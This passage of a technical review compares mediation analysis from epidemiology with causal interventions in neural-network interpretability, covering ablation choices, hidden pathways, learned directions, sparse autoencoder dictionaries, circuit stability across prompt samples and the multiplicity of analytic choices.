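| Toy network, β = −2.9 | 3 | −2.9 | 3,000% | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Toy network, β = −3.1 | 3 | −3.1 | −3,000% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Steroid programme | 0.042 | −0.181 | −30% | 0.19 | 0.38 |
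| Mahale's retrieval | 0.40 | −0.10 | 133% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

With the new measures, the jump between the two toy networks disappears, and the retrieval ranks below a pure mediator, which would score 1. The new measures also varied much less in the simulation with a true proportion of −19, where estimates of the mediated magnitude share stayed between 0.32 and 0.64.

The degree of suppression and the mediators' share of the combined absolute effect size both depend on how the analyst divides up the paths. In an example from Sium and colleagues, a treatment has a direct effect of 0.10 on a risk, an effect of 0.60 through blood pressure and an effect of −0.55 through inflammation. The degree of suppression is 0.88, and the mediators' share is 92%. If the analyst merges the two mediators into one indirect effect of 0.05, the degree of suppression drops to 0 and the share to 33%. This weakness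 matters more for networks than for trials, because a trial usually has a few mediators that researchers chose for medical reasons, while a network's effects can be divided by layer, head, neuron or edge, and each division can give a different answer. Both measures also lose the signs of the effects. For a component that is fully redundant with its bypass, the share is 0 or 1 depending on which indirect effect the analyst uses.

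Mahale prefers to leave out suppressed cases and report how many there were. He computes a share only if the direct effect has the same sign as the total effect and is no larger. He also drops steps whose total effect is close to zero, but counts them separately so that they do not inflate the suppression rate. In synthetic test runs, this excluded 80 of 240 steps, all of them inert, which the earlier code had treated as having purely direct effects. Excluding them raised a rank correlation from 0.698 to 0.855. This is more honest than ranking meaningless values. But the remaining average describes only the cases without suppression, and on a task like IOI, the components that oppose each other may be the most interesting.

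He rejects cutting 4/3 down to 1, because the suppressed step would then look like a pure mediator. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) does cut its ratios to the range from 0 to 1, but it reports the fraction that were originally outside and treats it as a sign of interaction between layers. A perfectly linear network can also produce values outside this range. In the toy network with β = −2.9, the output changes by 0.1 in total and by 2.9 when the mediator is frozen, so the paper's formula gives (0.1 − 2.9)/0.1 = −28. The paper found no values out of range and concluded that its networks behaved almost linearly. But in a network without connections that skip a layer, freezing a whole layer blocks every route, so the ratio is always 1, however nonlinear the network is.

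For a single component, it is best to report the indirect, direct and total effects, and to add the proportion mediated only when the indirect and direct effects have the same sign and the total effect is not small. The degree of suppression is also useful if the analyst states how the paths were divided. For a circuit, the equivalent is to report the ratio together with the scores of the circuit, the full model and the ablated model, and the average absolute difference per prompt. Readers can then see whether a faithfulness of 1 comes from a close match on every prompt or from errors that cancel.

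## Which variable is changed, and what it is set to

Every effect discussed so far depends on changing a mediator, but epidemiologists disagree about whether "changing the mediator" always describes one definite act. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, raised this problem for the many observational studies that had estimated how obesity affects mortality. People can lower their body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, by exercise or by liposuction, and their risk of death may differ even if they reach the same BMI. Hernán and Taubman concluded that a person's outcome "at a BMI of 20" is too vague to support a causal comparison.

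Suppose only fat affects a person's health. Losing 10 kg of fat lowers BMI as much as losing 10 kg of muscle, but only losing fat improves health. "The effect of lowering BMI" therefore has no single value, even for one person, and better data would not solve this problem.

The same problem affects mediators. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* (2019) discusses a trial that compared rehabilitation with advice alone. The mediator was physical activity, classed as low or high, and the outcome was leg function. The analysis assumes that every way of getting a patient to a given activity level has the same effect on leg function. The researchers consider this approximately true at best. A Belgian study of weight and chronic disease, *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases* (2024), needs the same assumption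 about ways of lowering BMI, and its researchers think it is unlikely to hold.

Pearl (2018), in a reply also called *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the complaint. He defines the effect of obesity by imagining a minimal intervention that sets obesity to a given level and changes nothing else. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, but pressure still affects how bumpy the ride is. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) adds that Hernán and Taubman's rule would also stop epidemiologists from treating high blood pressure as a cause.

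Pearl accepts that BMI is a coarse proxy and that a list of many factors would describe obesity better. If the list records fat and muscle separately, the two ways of losing 10 kg lead to different states, and the ambiguity in the example disappears. An activation in a neural network is a complete list of this kind, and researchers can carry out the minimal intervention that Pearl had to imagine. When they set a head's output to a chosen vector, the later layers receive only that vector from the head, so how it was produced makes no difference.

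The ambiguity returns if the researcher doesn't specify the vector. Pearl notes that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" gives a range of outcomes. "Ablate head L9H9" has the same problem until the researcher chooses what replaces the head's output.

### Four replacement values

Researchers commonly replace an activation with zero, with its average over a dataset, with its value on a randomly drawn prompt, or with its value on a matched reference input. These replacements can give different results. Suppose, for example, that an activation M is 4 on half of all prompts, including the main input, and 2 on the other half, including the reference input. The output is M².

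| Ablation | Replacement value | Effect being measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Y(a) − Y(a, 0) | 16 |
| Mean | The average of M, here 3 | Y(a) − Y(a, 3) | 7 |
| Resampled | M on a random prompt, here 2 or 4 | Y(a) − the average of Y(a, 2) and Y(a, 4) | 6 |
| Counterfactual input | M(a'), here 2 | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | 12 |

All four results are exact, but they measure different estimands, so none is an estimate of another. Only the last is the total indirect effect. If the output were M instead of M², mean and resampled ablation would both give an effect of 1, but zero ablation would give 4 and the reference input would give 2.

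Zero ablation shows what happens if the component outputs nothing, which is useful to someone who plans to delete it. But zero is not a special value for the later layers, which may never have received it. Mean and resampled ablation remove only what varies across the dataset, so if a head outputs the same vector on every prompt, they leave it in place, while zero ablation removes it.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much this matters for published circuits. The original study of the IOI circuit had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names, and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues used activations from individual prompts instead of averages, the score was systematically lower, though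 the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads rather than single connections. The score also rose with the number of prompts in the average, and the original study had used only about seven per sentence template, so the term "mean ablation" does not specify the procedure fully. Other choices in the procedure also changed the score, which was above 100% in some versions.

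The paper also examines a small Tracr model, for which the correct circuit should be known. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries information that the model uses only to tell positions apart. Resampling leaves this information intact because positions are the same for every text, so the connection seems unnecessary. Under zero ablation, which destroys the information, the connection becomes essential.

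An earlier study tested three search methods based on resampling, but its reference circuit included the connection, and the methods appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match resampling and adapted two of the methods to ablate connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task, and researchers decide that, often without noticing, when they choose a replacement value.

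### Activations outside the usual range

No prompt in the example gives M = 3, so mean ablation puts the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Patching only some coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods on language models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

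Their main example shows how this can mislead. A layer passes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, to three units, each of which outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers "class A" if the three outputs add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

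| Activation | h₁ to h₄ | Units 1, 2, 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of class A | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

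Both shifted activations give the answer "class A", but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. Getting the right answer this way doesn't show that the intervention found what separates the classes. A hidden pathway can also have effects that the test doesn't reveal. When they extend the network so that its answer also depends on a context number, the first shifted activation produces a third answer, "class C", at a context value of 0.9. No natural input produces that answer at the same context value.

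The last row shows a risk of mean ablation. The network classifies two activations as A, but their average has a score of 0, so the network doesn't classify the average as A.

It also shows a problem with one of the remedies that Grant and colleagues suggest, moving a patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural ones. For both shifted activations, that point is the average in the last row, where the score drops to 0. They take this as confirmation that leaving the natural range caused the original effect. But the second shifted activation sends exactly the same numbers to the next stage as a natural class A input, and this test would reject it too. Checking which units become active, which they also suggest, gives the right answer in both cases.

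Moving an activation outside its usual range is harmless if the change doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by a matrix that sends some direction to zero, moving the activation along that direction changes nothing downstream. The same is true if later layers use only the sign of a number and the patch changes only its size.

In other cases, whether a hidden pathway matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only that adding a vector will make a deployed model refuse a request, any pathway that produces the refusal is enough. But the patched run has to use the same pathways as an ordinary run to support the claim that the model normally refuses because of that vector.

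Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem when learning which part of an activation to patch. They added a training penalty for patched activations that are far from natural ones with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance between patched and natural activations without making the interventions less accurate. On synthetic data, an intervention trained only for closeness transferred better to new classes than one trained only to produce the intended output. They note that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

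### Concepts as directions

Some philosophers and epidemiologists hold that a variable can be a cause only if interventions on it are well defined, a rule that *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses. A raw activation meets this condition, but a concept such as gender or refusal does not automatically meet it, because no number in the network is labeled as that concept.

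Researchers look for a concept inside an activation in several ways. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activation, and its weights define a direction. Other methods learn a subspace, meaning one or more directions, by searching for patches that change the output as intended. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. With all of these methods, researchers have to infer that a direction matches the concept.

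Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, which both tend to rise with the concept, so a probe reads h₁ + h₂. The output equals h₁. A researcher can raise the probe's reading by 1 in at least three ways: adding 1 to h₁ raises the output by 1, adding 1 to h₂ leaves it unchanged, and adding 0.5 to each raises it by 0.5. The effect of "raising the concept by 1" therefore depends on how it is raised, just as the effect of lowering BMI depends on how it is lowered. A researcher who moves the activation along the probe's direction is choosing the third option.

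A misaligned probe also reintroduces the problem of measurement error. Suppose two runs differ only in h₁, by 1, and patching h₁ has an effect of 1. Patching along the probe's direction, which is 45 degrees away, moves each coordinate by 0.5 and has an effect of 0.5. The other half would be counted as a direct effect, just as part of the indirect effect was when a questionnaire recorded self-awareness with random errors.

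### A learned direction in a layer that does little

A wrong direction can also create an effect where there was none. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore equals x, and the signal passes through the third unit.

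The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but the output ignores it. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output but is always 0. Suppose a researcher runs x = 1 and patches from x = 5 along the direction that weights the first two units equally:

1. The units are (1, 0, 1) in one run and (5, 0, 5) in the other. The first two differ by 4 and 0, an average of 2.
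2. Patching along the direction adds this average to both units, which gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The second unit is now active, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is what it would be for x = 5, although the patch did not change the third unit. The difference between the runs came from the disconnected unit and reached the output through the dormant unit. Patching the first two units completely would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

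Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The name movers use information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction carrying this information with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They found one in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average.

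| Patch | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along the direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the researcher removes the part of it that the layer's output ignores, and patching the MLP's whole activation slightly helps the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both tests. Nothing later in the model completely ignores any part of the residual stream, so "disconnected" there means that the name movers don't use that part to decide where to attend. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is good evidence that such directions need not reflect anything the layer has learned.

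### The reply from the developers of DAS

Several of the method's developers responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept most of the measurements but reject the word "illusion". In their view, the results reveal how networks distribute information, and natural activations will almost always vary in directions that later layers ignore.

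Wu and colleagues show that the test can reject a correct answer. In the three-unit network, the third unit alone is the true mediator, but part of its direction is disconnected because changes to the second and third units that cancel each other don't affect the output. When they removed this part and patched along the rest, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the true direction looked like an illusion.

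The result depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length, although they note that the original code rescales it. With rescaling, the true and misleading directions both give an output of 5, so both pass. Without it, the misleading direction gives 2.6, and both fail. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, because the output is a single number that responds to only one direction, and that direction is what remains whichever one the researcher starts with. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers. Makelov and colleagues had already called the labels in the small network artificial, because rotating its hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the true one.

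Wu and colleagues also object that patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. A large percentage reduction in the logit difference may not change behaviour. For example, if the probability of one of two names falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the more likely name stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if this rarely changes the answer by itself. They are right, because the average difference before patching was about 3.5 logits, far larger than in the example with two names.

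The reply is stronger on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts that GPT-2 XL recalls, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this is likely to overfit. The IOI experiment avoids this problem because it tested on new names and sentence templates.

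The two groups disagree more about what researchers can conclude from a successful patch than about the network. Patching along the MLP direction had a real effect, so the layer's output can influence which name the model chooses. The effect doesn't show that the layer supplies this information on ordinary prompts, and the result of patching the whole activation is evidence that it doesn't.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

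In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain the problem more generally. They prove that, if the output is close to linear, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

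The two-coordinate example shows why this check is useful. The runs differ only in h₁, and patching along the 45-degree direction moves both coordinates by 0.5. The patch therefore has an effect of 0.5 whether the output equals h₁ or h₂, although the true effect of the activation is 1 if the output equals h₁ and 0 if it equals h₂. Recorded data on people could not separate two cases like these, but here a researcher can distinguish them with one more forward pass, by patching the whole activation and measuring the true effect.

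Training can favour misleading directions. The usual version of DAS rewards patches that make the intended answer more probable, so training keeps pushing for a larger effect even after the patch matches what the network does. On the CausalGym benchmark, the typical DAS score is two to three times that of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained DAS on the last state before the output, where patching everything must reproduce the total effect exactly. The learned direction's effect was far larger than the total effect under the usual objective, but close to it across fourteen models when the objective was to match the total effect. This is strong evidence that most of the excess comes from the training objective.

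It also affects the successful case in GPT-2. The learned direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% for the whole stream. The direction probably carries the order of the names, since it passed the other tests, but its training objective may have inflated its effect.

Patching the whole activation is an imperfect reference. Two subspaces could both carry the information and cancel, so that patching the whole activation has no effect even though patching either subspace alone does. Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot exclude this for the layer 8 MLP, but they think nearly exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. The additivity result is also only approximate where the output is strongly curved. If patching a learned subspace has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, that is a reason to look for a dormant pathway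 or a counterweight, but not proof of either.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid this problem, because they learn their features by reconstructing activations, and their training doesn't reward any effect on the output. But the list of features, or dictionary, depends on the size of the autoencoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one trained on the same model. Some could replace similar features that the smaller one already had. Others improved its reconstruction when added, so they carried information it had missed. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one.

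Leask and colleagues trained an autoencoder on another autoencoder's features and found that the features of a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so a larger autoencoder doesn't simply add features to a smaller one's list. They conclude that autoencoders do not provide a complete list of indivisible units, but may still be useful if researchers choose a size that suits the task.

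If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, a mediation analysis of the features is missing a mediator. Suppose the concept adds 3 logits to an answer. Its contribution is in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features leave out, so the analysis would count those 3 logits as bypassing every feature. With a larger dictionary, the same 3 logits might pass through one feature, or through two that each carry part of the concept.

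These interventions are all exact, since the researcher can subtract a feature's contribution and recompute everything downstream. The measured effect is specific to that feature in that dictionary. To attribute it to the concept, the researcher needs evidence that the feature is active when the concept is present, that it is inactive when the concept is absent, and that no other features also represent the concept.

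### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that "validation is not identification", and that interpretability researchers often confuse these two kinds of support for a causal claim. A validation score, such as faithfulness or the success rate of patches, measures what happened after an intervention. An identification assumption is the reason that result would single out the proposed mechanism. For example, a patch can have a large effect through a dormant pathway, so a large effect doesn't establish that the model normally uses the patched direction.

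They want papers to state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed, as economists already expect of each other.

Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers to show the need for this. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separating the two, and three did so in part. The other two, including the paper by Makelov and colleagues, kept them separate, and both were critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

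Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers and two coders, and again found no dedicated section. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders' agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed assumptions and 0.43 on whether it made the substitution, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The second audit therefore mainly shows what papers put in their abstracts, and the first, though smaller, is better evidence about what the papers contain.

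The argument doesn't depend on these counts, and it is right about claims that name a concept or a mechanism. It goes too far if it means that every patching result needs assumptions like those of a clinical trial, because measuring the effect of one exact patch on a given prompt requires only that the run be deterministic.

Many of the assumptions that Lin and Liu list for networks are also easier to check than those in economics or medicine. For example, a researcher who assumes that a patch avoids dormant pathways can patch the whole activation, remove the disconnected part of the direction, or look for units that become active only in the patched run. The assumption that a direction represents refusal is harder to test. A direction that represents danger, rudeness, or the end of a conversation could also make a model refuse, and patching it would have the same effect on the prompts in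 the experiment. To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher has to think of them first and then use prompts in which some are present and others are absent.

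## Averages over prompts and the analyst's choices

When a researcher patches one component on one prompt, the measured effect is exact for that prompt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that, by default, methods of this kind only support conclusions about one component on one prompt. But a claim such as "this head copies names in IOI" covers every IOI prompt, including untested ones. To support such a claim, researchers measure effects on a set of prompts, average the effects across prompts, and keep the components or connections with the largest averages.

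*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as estimation from a sample. The average effect over a dataset estimates the mean effect over all prompts of the relevant kind. Exact intervention gives the correct effect for each prompt in the dataset, but the prompts may still be unrepresentative, and the average may be a poor summary of the individual effects.

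### Averages that hide effects

Multiplying average effects can give the wrong indirect effect, as the earlier two-group population showed. The product can even be zero when every case has an indirect effect. Suppose the effect of treatment on the mediator and the effect of the mediator on the outcome are both +1 in half of all cases and both −1 in the other half. The indirect effect is then 1 in every case, but both averages are 0, and so is their product.

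Patching avoids this problem by measuring the indirect effect on each prompt. The problem would return only if a researcher averaged the activation changes and the gradients separately across prompts and then multiplied the two averages.

Even with patching, real effects can cancel when averaged over prompts. If a component has an indirect effect of +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest, its mean effect is 0, although it affects the output on every prompt.

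| Component | Effect on half of the prompts | Effect on the other half | Mean | Mean absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Selective | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposed | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean makes the opposed component look inactive. The mean absolute effect corrects this but gives the first three components the same score. The effects on individual prompts distinguish all four components, and a researcher already has these effects from computing the mean.

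Effects can also cancel within a single prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that a component's scores can sum to nearly zero across token positions when they have opposite signs. Summing absolute scores avoids this, but it is riskier with approximate scores, because their errors no longer cancel either. For example, if attribution patching gives an inactive component scores of 0.5 and −0.5 on alternate prompts, the mean is correctly 0, but the mean absolute score is 0.5.

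### Circuits that combine several mechanisms

A selective component may belong to a mechanism that the model uses on only some of the prompts. Averaging can then merge several mechanisms into one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this by deliberately mixing two tasks in equal parts. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit with the top 5% of edges had these faithfulness scores:

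| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits and 70% appeared in just one. So a circuit's high faithfulness on a dataset is no evidence that the model handles every prompt in it the same way.

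The same thing can happen within what researchers call a single task. The paper built 32 variants of four tasks, for example by using three people instead of two in IOI, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. A transfer counted as a failure only if faithfulness dropped by more than the sampling noise. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. One-way transfer is ambiguous, because the circuit for the harder variant may include everything in the easier one's circuit and more. The seven complete failures are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

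Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also found that IOI circuits for single prompts form distinct clusters, which use different signals to identify the correct name. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the groups had almost no overlap. The paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to obtain, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because circuits with different edges can compute the same thing.

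One remedy is to divide the prompts into groups before averaging. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* groups prompts with similar patterns of edge scores and finds a circuit for each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses, which researchers can test by running each circuit on the other groups' prompts.

### How much a circuit depends on the sample

Even when a model uses the same mechanism on every prompt, a different sample of prompts can give a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt, for IOI and the greater-than task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With scores from edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

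The exact effects, which have been described as volatile, have a standard deviation across prompts of about half their mean. This is not a serious obstacle to estimating the mean, because the standard error over 100 prompts would be only 5% of the mean. Rerunning any prompt would give the same effect, so the spread is not measurement noise.

Small errors matter more when a researcher uses the averages to choose edges. Suppose two edges have true mean effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and the circuit has room for only one. With independent standard errors of 5%, the weaker edge would rank higher in nearly 40% of samples, so the circuit would often change between samples even though both effects were estimated fairly precisely.

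Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much whole circuits change. The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing prompts from the existing dataset with replacement. They drew 100 such datasets for each combination of model and task, and used each one to find a circuit with EAP-IG, a refined version of EAP. The Jaccard index between circuits, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.561.

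| Model | IOI | Subject-verb agreement | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 1.00 | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The low values for Llama on IOI are hard to interpret because these circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of the prompts. Their instability tells us little about circuits that work. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is more informative, since those circuits gave a different answer from the model on only 11% of prompts and still had an average index of 0.67.

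Circuits from newly generated datasets were more alike than those from bootstrap samples, with an average index of 0.790, and circuits from paraphrased prompts reached 0.799. This is odd because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a new sample of the same size. The gap suggests that the datasets also differed in some other way, such as their size. The stability under paraphrasing need not conflict with the two separate groups of circuits in *Demystifying Variance*. Those circuits came from single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged over datasets, and an average over several mechanisms can be stable.

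*Demystifying Variance* attributes part of the instability to the approximation in EAP-IG, which multiplies the whole change in an activation by the average slope of the output as the input moves from reference to main. The paper's alternative, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each stage by the change in the activation at that stage, then adds the products. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 3, and from 1 to 4 in the second half, where the slope is 1. CEAP's score is 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6, which equals the actual change in the output, while EAP-IG's score is 4 × 2 = 8.

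For each of three tasks, the paper took four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four models. CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. Some of the variation between samples can therefore be avoided without collecting more prompts.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A simpler check is to repeat the whole search on new data, as *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) did for protein models with five samples.

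### Power and significance

Older mediation studies often had too few participants to detect the effects being tested. In *Required Sample Size to Detect the Mediated Effect*, Fritz and MacKinnon (2007) calculated the sample sizes needed for six common tests. *Mediators of Physical Activity on Neurocognitive Function* reports recommendations of 50–100 people for a small to moderate effect with bootstrap methods, and 400 to more than 20,000 with stepwise procedures like Baron and Kenny's.

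Stepwise procedures need such large samples partly because they first test the total effect. *Power Anomalies in Testing Mediation* shows that this test can have much less power than a test of the indirect effect, even when the two effects are equal. Suppose treatment, mediator and outcome all have a standard deviation of 1, both paths have a coefficient of 0.4, and there is no direct effect. The total effect is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. With 100 people, a test of the total effect succeeds about 35% of the time, while tests of the two paths both succeed more than 95% of the time. Baron and Kenny's procedure would usually stop at the first step and miss the mediation. Newsom (2025) recommends skipping the test of the total effect and computing a confidence interval for the indirect effect.

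For a single prompt in a deterministic network, the effect can be computed exactly, so it needs no significance test. For an average over prompts, researchers can often generate thousands of prompts easily from templates, which makes low power much easier to fix than in a clinical trial. With that many prompts, however, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. If a head's effect has a mean of 0.01 logits and a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, then 10,000 prompts give a standard error of 0.003, so the effect is highly significant but probably too small to matter.

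Thousands of prompts can still be a small sample if they come from only a few templates. The same problem occurs in trials that recruit whole organisations. *Required sample size to detect mediation in 3-level implementation studies* examined 17,496 designs for such trials and found that the number of organisations affected power more than the number of people in each. No design with fewer than 40 organisations had adequate power. For a network, the variance of the average effect is roughly

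(variance between templates) / (number of templates) + (variance within templates) / (number of prompts).

With ten templates whose effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average cannot fall below 0.16, however many names the researcher uses in each template. The bootstrap should resample whole templates, because resampling individual prompts would make the average look more precise than it is.

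### Thousands of ways to analyse one task

A researcher also chooses how to score edges, what to replace activations with and how large the circuit may be. Psychologists know that trying many analyses and reporting the most favourable one can make almost anything look significant. One response is to run every defensible combination of these choices and report how much the results vary.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for GPT-2 small on IOI. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, so Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would describe the model in the same way. He published his analysis plan before the main run. He crossed seven choices, taking every option from an existing implementation: the scoring method, the type of ablation, the source of corrupted prompts,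 the evaluation metric, the threshold for circuit size, the prompt format and the random seed. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations.

In 8,279 of these combinations, no circuit met the required score. For each of the other 7,561, a fixed rule turned the circuit into a short statement of where it mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two combinations drawn at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) described a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) described a sparse circuit in the late layers.

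| Combinations compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, with only the layers in the statement | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, compared in the same way as the row above | 38.2% |

The evaluation metric made the largest difference of the seven choices, but most pairs still disagreed when it was held fixed. The drop to 27.1% shows that much of the original disagreement was about size. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and about 60% were at one of those extremes. Mahale acknowledges that size distorted several of his overall figures. The 27.1% figure is the better measure of disagreement about where a behaviour is located, and it is still above the 20% limit he had set in advance. The discovered circuits agreed more often than random ones of the same size, so they do contain information about the model.

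Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered the disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%. Collecting more prompts would therefore not have brought Mahale's analysts into agreement. This small effect does not contradict Méloux and colleagues, because the statements are too coarse to reflect most changes in individual edges.

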